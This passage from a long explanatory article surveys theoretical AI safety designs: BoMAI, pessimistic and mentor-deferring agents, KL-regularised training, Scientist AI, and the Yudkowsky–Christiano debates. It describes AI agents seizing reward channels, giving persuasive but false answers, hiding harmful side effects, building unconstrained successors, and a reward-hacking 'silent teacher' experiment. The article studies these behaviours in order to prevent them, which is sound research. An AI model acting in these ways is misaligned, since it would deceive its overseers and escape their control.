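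The bound can also be far too large to be useful in practice. A prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to a program about as long as a dozen typed letters, which is far too short to describe the world or a person. Even if the true environment and the mentor's policy both had that weight, and η × Ent(w) were 1, the bound would be 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so it would not rule out that many episodes under the mentor's full control. The real number could be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

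Another theorem compares rewards. Let Vᵢ(B) be the reward that BoMAI can really expect in episode i and Vᵢ(h) the reward the mentor could expect in its place. Then, with probability 1,

lim inf (Vᵢ(B) − Vᵢ(h)) ≥ 0 as i grows without limit.

For any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. This follows from two results showing that BoMAI's chosen world-model comes to predict accurately the consequences of BoMAI's own plan and of the mentor's behaviour. If the mentor would do noticeably better, the model eventually predicts this, and BoMAI switches to a plan that is at least as good.

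Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They suspect that BoMAI would go far beyond it, because people learn only a fraction of what they could from their observations, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. They proved only a minimum level of performance set by one particular mentor, so the guarantee would be very weak if that mentor were incompetent.

### Penalizing memory

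The designers point out a gap in the argument about the door. The reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory. In one world-model, the reward is whatever the operator typed, while in another it is whatever the memory contains, even if something outside the room changes it later. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. An agent that plans with the second model has a reason to care about the outside world, even though the episode's real rewards are already fixed.

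The evidence can't distinguish between these models, so Cohen and colleagues use the prior to do so. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine with two working tapes. During an episode, the machine can use only a short tape of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can also use an unlimited tape. The model's prior weight is proportional to β to the power of ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. A model can use less memory during an episode by treating the outside world as frozen and catching up on events afterwards.

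Suppose a model of the room alone takes 1,000 cells, and one that models the room and relevant outside events at the same time takes 1,010. With β = 0.5, the first model gets 1,024 times as much weight from this part of the prior. With β = 0.1, it gets 10 billion times as much.

The safety theorem calls a world-model benign if its reward corresponds to something in the real world that does not depend on the outside effects of the agent's actions in that episode. It states that

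the probability that, from some episode on, every chosen world-model is benign → 1 as β → 0.

The proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any sufficiently accurate world-model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model. The chosen models eventually become accurate and, with a strict enough penalty, are very likely to end up using no more memory than the true model. Under the assumption, a model that meets both conditions must be benign.

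The theorem doesn't identify the first safe episode. The designers expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This order is plausible, but they argue for it only informally. Their formulas also imply a tradeoff. A smaller β makes eventual safety more certain, but it also reduces the prior weight of the true environment. That weight is in the denominator of the bound on the mentor's work, so reducing it weakens the guarantee about how soon BoMAI can manage without help.

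### Evidence from ten control tasks

BoMAI has not been tested experimentally, but Cohen and colleagues did look for evidence about the memory assumption. They used a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. For each task, they chose the neural network that used the least memory among those that had scored above the median. They measured memory by the number of units in the widest inner layer, and task size by how many numbers describe the task's state. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels.

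| Task | Numbers describing the state | Units in the widest inner layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally went with wider networks, which agrees with the idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory. But the networks for the two walking tasks with 24-number states differ in width by a factor of four, so something other than the size of the state also matters. Programmers choose a network's width and may make it larger than necessary. At least some of these agents also used deep Q-learning, which learns how good each action is without having to predict the environment.

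The assumption concerns a narrower comparison between two models that predict the same observations, one of which also tracks outside events. The designers did not claim to have settled the question. They proposed comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but found no existing data for this. Cohen and colleagues reported the same ten results in the 2021 version.

### Whole worlds and 2¹⁰⁰ plans

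Part of BoMAI cannot be run because its reward and safety results both assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Between episodes, the operator goes home, talks to people and reads the news, all of which can affect what the operator types next. A completely accurate world-model therefore has to cover the world outside the room as well as the room itself. In the designers' words, BoMAI "has to simulate the entire world, alongside many other world-models". The agent's list of possible policies must also include the mentor's exact policy, so BoMAI needs a perfect description of a human's choices, much as HCH does.

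Developers could use a smaller list of hypotheses that a real computer could handle. That list would almost certainly omit the true hypothesis, and the agent could never assign it any probability. The agent might still work well, but these theorems would not apply to it.

Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable". It is also incomputable, because a Turing machine on its list may run forever on the unlimited tape between episodes, and deciding whether the machine will ever reach the next episode is the halting problem again.

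Planning would be too expensive even with one simple world-model. If BoMAI has two possible actions at each step and an episode lasts 100 steps, the number of action sequences is

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰.

A computer that checked a billion billion sequences per second would need about 40,000 years for one episode. This count leaves out the percepts. A full plan must specify an action after each possible percept, and with two possible percepts per step there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, histories to consider. Two actions per step is also very few, since BoMAI's actions are pieces of text. With 1,000 texts to choose from at each step, there would be 10³⁰⁰ action sequences.

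This search is finite, like the search through all games of chess, and programs can approximate it by exploring only the most promising branches. Researchers had already built practical approximations of AIXI, and the designers hoped that BoMAI would inform safe ones. They compared it to minimax, an exhaustive method of searching a game tree that came long before the game-playing program AlphaZero. Critics discussed tractability in 2019. The comparison supports studying the design, but while winning games can show that an approximation of minimax works, earning high rewards would not show that an approximation of BoMAI was unambitious. The designers accepted that anyone who reused their safety features would need a new analysis.

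### Answers that look good to the operator

Even a perfect BoMAI might give bad answers, because its reward comes from the operator's opinion. Suppose a correct proposal for a cancer treatment is hard to follow and would earn a reward of 0.7, while a wrong one with a persuasive explanation would earn 0.9. BoMAI would present the wrong one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that the reward favours correct answers only as far as the operator can recognize them. A human simulator in ELK has the same problem.

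They reply that this kind of failure is not dangerous in the way that seizing power is, so people can keep trying until the system works. If a proposal turns out to be wrong, the operators, who now understand the problem better, can ask for another. They then use another episode to get BoMAI's strongest case against the second proposal. If that case persuades them, they become better judges of BoMAI's later proposals.

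This works if people notice the failures and recover from them. A wrong treatment can still harm patients, although BoMAI gains nothing from the harm. The argument against a proposal is also chosen to convince, so the operators may need an argument against that argument, and so on. They might never reach a step they could check, as with the obfuscated claim that a number is prime.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues described two variants meant to favour correct answers. One puts two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither can gain by influencing the outside world. The debate gives each agent an opponent that looks for mistakes, but it relies on the hope that false arguments are harder to defend than true ones.

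The other variant replaces the reward with a test of what the operator has learned. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states a probability that it will happen. The agent's score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of 1 minus that probability if it doesn't. Suppose the agent assigns an event a 90% probability. Its expected score is −0.69 if the operator answers 50%, and −0.33, the highest possible, if the operator answers 90%. The agent therefore does best by making the operator's beliefs match its own. It learns from a record of how earlier events turned out and predicts the rest of that record as if its actions could not affect it, so it has no reason to make an event happen.

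This gives the agent a much better reason to inform the operator, but only about events whose outcomes people eventually record. It helps less with questions such as whether a plan is wise, unless someone can turn them into forecasts. Neither variant makes the agent easier to run, since both still need a list of hypotheses that includes the true world.

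## Agents that defer to a mentor, and attempts to approximate them

BoMAI's safety depends on a sealed room and on rewards that stop when the door opens. Most of the work people want from an AI has to happen outside such a room, so later agents in the AIXI family act in the open world. To stay safe there, they avoid anything new, and a mentor takes over when they have no safe plan.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

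*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a pessimistic agent that learns as AIXI does but plans with only its most probable world-models, rather than the average of them all. It adds models in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then judges each plan by the model in which that plan gets the least reward, and follows the plan whose worst case is best.

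In the invented example below, an agent that averages would choose the bold plan, worth about 0.79, over the cautious one, worth 0.59.

| World-model | Probability | Reward from the bold plan | Reward from the cautious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps A, B and C. The bold plan then earns 0.1 in the worst case and the cautious plan earns 0.5, so the agent chooses the cautious plan. With β = 0.8, it keeps only A and B. The worst cases are then 0.8 for the bold plan and 0.6 for the cautious plan, so the agent chooses the bold plan.

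Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent could miss good strategies that a person would have shown it. It therefore also keeps a list of models of its mentor. At each step it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward X that this mentor would earn in this world. If Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan and Z is a random positive number, the mentor chooses the next action when

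X > Y + Z, or when Y = 0.

In the example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.5. If X is drawn as 0.85 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the mentor takes over with probability (0.85 − 0.5) / 2, or 17.5%.

The rule may also help prevent an agent from seizing the keyboard that controls its reward, as AIXI would. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether its reward depends on what someone types or on how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the first model but perhaps 0.1 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.8 under both. An agent that keeps both models does the honest work. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument, and add that reassuring arguments should be held to stricter standards than worrying ones.

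### Events without precedent

Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the agent copying its program to another computer. Let μ be the true environment, and let μᴱ be a model that agrees with μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. BoMAI's designers had to guard against this kind of ambiguity, but this agent relies on it for safety. If the agent keeps μᴱ among its models, any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses a different plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero.

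The theorem states that

the probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w(μᴱ),

where w(μᴱ) is the prior weight of μᴱ. The designers do not have to define E, or even be able to recognize it. They need a mentor who would not cause it and a β close enough to 1. The theorem also requires the true environment to be on the agent's list, and a program must be able to detect E within the limits on time and memory that the designers set for the world-models.

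β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w(μᴱ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 8 × 10⁻³³. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first act alone for a long time, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent took over. If that probability reached 0.5, and describing E took 20 extra bits, 1 − β could be as large as about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 should outperform many people, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. With β much closer to 1, the agent can rely only on patterns it is almost certain about, which could limit its performance.

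They proved that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. They did not show how quickly either happens, and they knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, where a single irreversible mistake can ruin everything that follows.

The agent can learn to act differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent learns to favour heads, and an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices do not come from a fair coin. Reaching that certainty is itself an unprecedented event. When β is close enough to 1, the safety theorem implies that the mentor will probably make the choice that brings the observer to 99%, after the agent's choices have supplied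 most of the evidence. A trustworthy mentor might similarly complete a harmful sequence of actions that it would never have started.

Cohen and Hutter say they gave up tractability to get the theorem, and their agent is practical only with a very simple list of models. An appendix gives an algorithm for a nearly optimal version of the agent. The algorithm examines every possible history up to a horizon, which is 459 steps with a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01. If each step has only four possible combinations of an action and what follows it, there are about 10²⁷⁶ histories to examine.

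### Rewards too good to risk

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect with a simpler rule. Its agent averages over all its models, as AIXI does. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as a large negative number, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from trying a new scheme and a risk of losing a great deal.

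The mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower. With L = 1,000, if the probability of getting −L forever is p, the value is at most 1 − 1,001p, so a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough for the mentor to take over. There can be several mentors, and at random moments one of them takes control for longer so that the agent can learn from it.

The safety theorem depends on how easily a program can identify the present moment. For example, a short program might read the history and stop the first time the agent opens a network connection. The prior must give some weight to the possibility that endless losses start there, because nothing in the past contradicts it. If the program is short enough for the chosen L, the predicted value falls to −1 and a mentor takes over. Good or bad news can trigger this, and so can an arbitrary event that a short program can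 detect, such as the history reaching exactly 2⁴⁰ bits.

For an event E that a program of K(E) bits can detect, Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

L ≥ 2 to the power of (K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. C is a constant that does not depend on E. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this one allows no probability of failure and does not depend on the prior weight of the true environment. But each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the agent needs, and a program that detects a real catastrophe from an agent's raw inputs and outputs could be very long.

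The other main theorem limits regret, which is how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. The bound on the sum of squared shortfalls over T steps grows roughly as T²ᐟ³ × ln T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed T whatever the agent does. With a discount of 0.99, L = 1,000, a single mentor, and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the true environment, the full bound given by Ebtekar and Cohen falls below T only after about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, or 700 billion years at a million steps per second. If L is large enough to cover a 100-bit event, the figure rises to about 10¹⁸⁸ steps, even ignoring C. The agent may do well much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

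### How long the mentor stays

Ebtekar and Cohen describe the mentors' share of the work as vanishing, and their formulas show how fast. At step t, if no mentor is in control, the probability that one starts a random turn is

η = t to the power of −1/3,

and the turn lasts

H = ln t / (6 × (1 − γ)) steps,

where γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Between turns the agent acts for (1 − η) / η steps on average, so the mentors' share near step t is

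H / (H + (1 − η) / η).

The paper does not list these shares, but they follow directly. For γ = 0.99, with which the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead, they are:

| Step t | Chance of starting a turn | Length of a turn | Mentors' share of steps | Time to reach t at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% | 12 days |
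| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% | 32 years |
| 10¹² | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% | 32,000 years |

These figures exclude the steps on which the agent calls a mentor because it predicts a low value. An agent that looks further ahead defers to mentors more often. With γ = 0.999, the mentors still take 78% of the steps around step one billion and 32% around step 10¹².

A guarantee in the limit does not constrain behaviour over any finite period, however long. A company that ran this agent for a million steps would need its mentors for most of them, and much of the safety would come from the mentors' own judgement. The agent would hardly be competitive with one that works alone. Designers could make the mentors' turns shorter or rarer, but they would then need a new proof of the regret bound. The 2020 agent is harder to assess, because its theorem gives no schedule from which to calculate the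 mentor's share of the steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several other limitations:

- The agent is incomputable. Restricting its models to events that a program can detect quickly would help, but the resulting algorithm would still be very slow.
- It treats good and bad novelty alike. If the mentors could never achieve some superhuman result, the agent may be unable to achieve it either.
- The mentors must never cause the bad event, even when they take over a situation that another policy created.
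- The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop it.

They want experiments to test whether any value of L makes the agent safe enough without making it useless. They also expect theory to remain necessary, because good experimental results may not generalize.

### From small games to language models

People have run approximations of AIXI itself. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the list of all computable environments with a mixture of small models that predict what comes next from the recent past. They also sampled possible futures at random instead of searching them all. They tested the program's learning and planning on small games, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. The program had no mentor, and playing tic-tac-toe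 can't show whether an agent would seek power in the outside world.

A closer test of the safety ideas came from language models. Developers often begin with a base model that predicts human text, then train it by reinforcement learning while penalizing it for moving too far from the base model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model takes action a with probability p(a) and the base model takes it with probability q(a), the divergence is

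KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all actions.

A model that always does something the base model does 1% of the time has a divergence from the base model of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Keeping the trained model close to an imitation of people is meant to prevent it from doing anything that people would never do.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this hope can fail when the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator cannot rule out the hypothesis that the human demonstrators behave normally until some new event E and then do whatever earns the most reward, because this hypothesis fits every demonstration made before E. If describing the switch takes 40 extra bits, the hypothesis keeps at least about 2⁻⁴⁰ of the imitator's posterior probability. The trained agent can wait for E and then behave as the hypothesis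 predicts, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be about 28 nats, however long it continues. An unrefuted hypothesis makes the pessimistic agent cautious, but here it lets the trained agent seek reward while staying close to the imitator.

More demonstrations hardly help. Some simple events occur for the first time during them, but there are always others that have never occurred. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

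### The silent teacher

To look for the same weakness in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model then close to the best available. One copy played a student. The agent played a teacher and was rewarded for each of the student's replies according to how positive another model judged the reply to be. The agent could diverge from the original Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. They built this limit into the agent's architecture because the usual penalty proved hard to tune.

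The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once both sides had fallen silent, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns.

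GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the 20-nat agent was silent even more often. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

Under a limit of 10 nats, an agent can always follow a pattern to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 22,026. The researchers doubted that the teacher kept answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. The agent was therefore probably much further from human behaviour than from the base model's prediction of it.

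The experiment was small, but it is good evidence that the limit can fail to preserve human-like behaviour. It included three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because that agent had not learned to earn much reward. They also acknowledged that the experiment did not test the whole theory. The theory assumes that strategies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple because they are optimal, whereas silence would have been simple under any reward.

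### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues proposed replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had described in 2022. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of its most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator gives them 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help 20% of the time.

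If the true model of the human demonstrator is in the set, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. If the true model was on the original list, the designers can make it as likely as they wish that it stays in the set.

As with the other mentor schemes, the guarantee on human effort is loose. It is that the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum. An agent that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this, and would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

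The Mixtral experiment did not test this remedy, because the researchers did not know a practical way to approximate it. They suggested that a group of differently trained models might be a step towards it, but were reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe was possible. The group would have to cover every plausible way the demonstrator might behave, and it is hard to know whether it does.

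The experiment did preserve the guarantee that the agent never exceeds its permitted divergence from Mixtral. How much protection this gives depends on the size of the limit. An outcome that is impossible under Mixtral stays impossible, but a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, and raising a one-in-a-billion outcome to even odds takes only 9.7 nats of divergence. The guarantee people want, closeness to a trusted human, did not carry over to the trained imitation.

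A short list of world-models would weaken the theorems about unprecedented events even more. A developer could run the pessimistic agent with such a list and add a model in which each known danger leads to zero reward. The agent would then avoid those dangers, provided that the models detected them. But Cohen and Hutter wanted to cover dangers that nobody had thought to specify, which requires the enormous list of models that makes the agent impractical.

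### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal has no mentor and tries to build a system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discussed whether a "Scientist AI" could be a safer alternative, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal argument for its safety. The core of the system is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. The predictor is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of data.

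The training data distinguish facts from reports. A verified measurement goes in as a fact, while most other text goes in as a record that a particular person made a claim. The predictor then has to judge whether the claim is true, and is not supposed to learn to repeat it. No training signal may depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction, so training never rewards the predictor for steering events.

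Before the system releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the harm the answer could cause. LawZero, the non-profit developing the idea, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction.

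The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the factor by which training can increase that fraction. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion. If C were 10¹² instead, the limit would be 1, which would rule nothing out.

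The argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors in judging safety, and that such patterns are rare. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences, so dangerous predictors could become more common only if they happened to be linked to something that training does reward. These are reasons to expect R and C to be small, but they are not measurements of a trained system.

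The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computation, misuse by people, or agents that someone builds around the predictor. Safety is also relative to the ideal posterior, which may miss a danger that the data do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that separates facts from reports but give no complete algorithm for it, so an engineer could not run the proposal as written.

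The two kinds of statement closely resemble the two reporters in ELK. Asking for the probability that the diamond is in the vault should give the direct translator's answer, and asking what a guard would say should give the human simulator's. Whether the first question gets a factual answer depends on how the predictor interprets it after training. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the data more compactly than alternatives do, a premise they say needs empirical support.

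They acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved", because the predictor may hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. They argue that safety does not require a complete solution, because a dangerous predictor would still have to make the rare pattern of coordinated errors. Bengio took the same position in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, arguing that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. LawZero says the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

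Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that the biggest practical objection used to be that customers want agents. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes the predictor can become part of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The silent teacher is a reason to test that belief carefully. A predictor that represents its uncertainty accurately assigns small probabilities to many strange possibilities, and a system that uses the predictor to search for reward may find one that yields high reward.

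## What authors and critics said at the time

HCH and the AIXI-based agents were never presented as schemes that anyone could run as written, so critics achieved little by pointing out that nobody can assemble an endless tree of people or weigh every computable world. Most of the dispute was about what would follow from an ideal that could not be run.

It is easy to confuse three claims in these disputes: that the procedure cannot run as written, that nobody will find a useful approximation, and that the idea would be wrong even if it ran. A mathematical proof can establish the first claim permanently. The second is a forecast. Building a useful approximation would refute it, while each year without one supports it only a little. Critics have to argue for the third claim, because nobody can run the ideal version to test it.

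### What the designers conceded

When Christiano named HCH in January 2016, he called it an "inaccessible ideal". In the same post he guessed that, among the versions people could build, only the one with a learner would be as capable as the system inside it. Neither Ought nor OpenAI later built the versions side by side, so there is no result to check his guess against. In a later comment under the post, Rafael Harth similarly called HCH impossible to implement but useful to the extent that people could approximate it. He thought it unclear whether any human, given an hour per question, would make the full tree superintelligent.

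Cohen and colleagues were as frank in 2019, when they called BoMAI wildly intractable and hoped it would inform safe approximations.

ELK differs in that an engineer could have coded several of its training strategies. But Christiano and colleagues were looking for a procedure that would match an unfamiliar model of the world to human concepts, and they did not expect anyone to have time to run it. They wanted only to convince themselves that a team of people, or an amplification tree, could run it given enough time.

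### Yudkowsky on amplification, 2018

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote objections to iterated amplification in March 2018, and Christiano added replies. Yudkowsky's objections were predictions, since Ought had not yet reported any trials and the experiments on algorithmic tasks came out later that year.

He first argued that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces fluent Chinese replies. If the system orders a meal, the man cannot make it choose the dish he likes. Similarly, a tree of well-meaning people might carry out a plan that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not influence it. Christiano replied that he did not assume the whole would inherit the goodness of its parts. He thought trouble came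 from particular kinds of optimization. He planned to start with weak agents that did not perform those kinds of optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat.

Yudkowsky also thought the tree could not invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the loss changes. He asked how people who start the day knowing only arithmetic, and understand algebra by evening, could invent it together. They could mechanically operate a program that runs an advanced AI, but then the AI would do the thinking without using their judgment. He was not sure that a tree of people with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

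Christiano replied that they could run the experiment. But inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so he first wanted Yudkowsky to say more exactly which simpler tasks he thought would fail. They did not agree on a task in that exchange. Ought's trials later that year used reading questions and programming puzzles, which are too different from Yudkowsky's example to settle the disagreement.

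Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which Christiano had offered as a model for amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead and finds better moves than its neural network would choose alone. The network learns to predict those moves, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Yudkowsky replied that this works because the rules of Go determine who has won. He imagined a network whose moves improve the longer it runs, but only up to a point. One could train a copy to jump straight to the state the network reaches after 100 steps, then run the copy for 200 more. This saves time but does not raise the limit, and without an outside score there is no way to tell whether the system is still improving. In HCH the people's own opinions are the only score. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for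 as long as they liked, but he did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even in short sessions.

### The price of a faithful copy

Yudkowsky was most interested in the proposal's use of imitation. Developers can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as changing the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. An AI rewarded only for the solved cube could add a hidden function like this to the program, while an exact imitation of an honest programmer would not.

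Imitating a person exactly at a task is harder than doing the task well. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that reproduced every human ability would also need abilities that humans lack, and Yudkowsky saw no way it could be less than a superintelligence. Developers would then have to trust a very powerful AI before they had finished the method for making such an AI trustworthy.

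An inexact copy of a person might be enough, depending on how it differed from the original. Yudkowsky thought a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would be fairly safe. But a copy that only had to fool human examiners could hide anything they couldn't detect.

He also estimated what it would cost to expose a dishonest copy. As he understood an earlier version of the plan, developers would train a million predictors of human behaviour and check them against real people wherever they disagreed. Suppose a dishonest predictor reserves one millionth of its probability for harmful messages and is otherwise perfect. Each real message then favours an honest predictor by a factor of 1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶), so after n messages the odds against the dishonest one are about

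e to the power of (n / 1,000,000) to 1.

Seven million messages give odds of about 1,100 to 1. If each message takes a person a day of thought, that is about 19,000 person-years. Yudkowsky doubled the number of messages to allow for dishonest predictors that gamble and get lucky.

Christiano thought that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He accepted that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold one would leave the approach "almost totally doomed". He had already become pessimistic about using a large group of predictors, and now placed more hope in verification and in making a model's reasoning visible. A stronger overseer would need to understand a weaker model's thinking well enough to notice a hidden side effect. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him this was impossible, he would be largely convinced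 that his approach was doomed. The reporter in ELK, which he and his colleagues described three years later, is meant to do much the same thing as this overseer.

Yudkowsky concluded that amplification could not produce an aligned powerful AI unless its developers already had an aligned superintelligence. This claim is about approximations, and he explicitly rejected the milder reading that the method needed a few more insights. He also recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but thought that other approaches to alignment faced most of them too.

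### Cohen's prizes for objections, 2019

In early 2019 Michael Cohen published a first version of BoMAI online and offered prizes for comments, including any that found errors. He awarded $365, including $180 to Wei Dai and $145 to Christiano.

Christiano first asked why anyone with the resources to run BoMAI would want it. A developer with such a good model of physics could simulate a human and give them a long time to think, which seemed to him both safer and more useful. Cohen answered that BoMAI would be vastly superhuman because it would learn nearly everything that could be learned from its observations. He also expected it to work well long before it had a perfect model. Its prior at that time penalized slow world-models, so it would begin with rough, fast ones. He thought these could be good enough, since people manage well enough with very rough models of each other.

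Christiano then noted that an agent with two possible actions at each step evaluates 2^n action sequences before it acts, where n is the number of steps in the episode. He asked whether the agent would be smarter than a group of 2^n people. The people could run the same exhaustive search and tie with the agent, but they would probably find something cleverer to do. Nobody could assemble such a group either, so the comparison doesn't count against BoMAI's safety, but it does weaken the claim that BoMAI uses its computation well.

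Cohen conceded that he had not solved tractable general intelligence. He expected developers to replace the exhaustive search with a selective one. They would then have to check that the new search could not produce something with its own goals, and he was content to leave that research for later. Christiano was sympathetic but would have preferred to start by assuming what a realistic planning algorithm can do, then show how to use such an algorithm safely.

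Christiano's objection about limits concerned the proof more directly. He liked asymptotic analysis but thought that anyone who studies safety in the limit should also study competitiveness in the limit. An agent might become safe only by moving into a regime where it is hopelessly slow, and the limit would then be a poor guide to finite agents, the only kind anyone could use. Cohen agreed with the principle but did not think BoMAI's safety depended on such a shift.

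Christiano also thought this kind of safety was easier to prove than Cohen had made it seem. He argued that if a bad world-model makes the agent misbehave by making a false prediction, the model loses probability each time, so after enough episodes it no longer controls the agent. This argument allows any finite number of disasters and assumes the agent survives them all. Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof that did not depend on trying unsafe behaviour and learning from the result.

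### A lookup table that beats physics

Christiano's most effective objection was to the first version's prior, which reduced a world-model's weight for every computing step the model used during an episode, but not for work done beforehand. If an honest simulation of the world needs 10¹⁵ steps per episode, and each step multiplies the simulation's weight by 0.999, the penalty divides that weight by about e^(10¹²).

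A rival model could simulate the same physics in advance, compute the predictions for the first N episodes under every possible series of actions, and store them in a table. During an episode it would only have to look up the answer. Its description would be barely longer than the honest simulation's, because it adds only an instruction to make the table and a short way of writing N. The honest simulation would overtake it only after more episodes than the largest number a program of about a trillion bits can specify, so the speed penalty would have almost none of its intended effect during any lifetime the agent could have.

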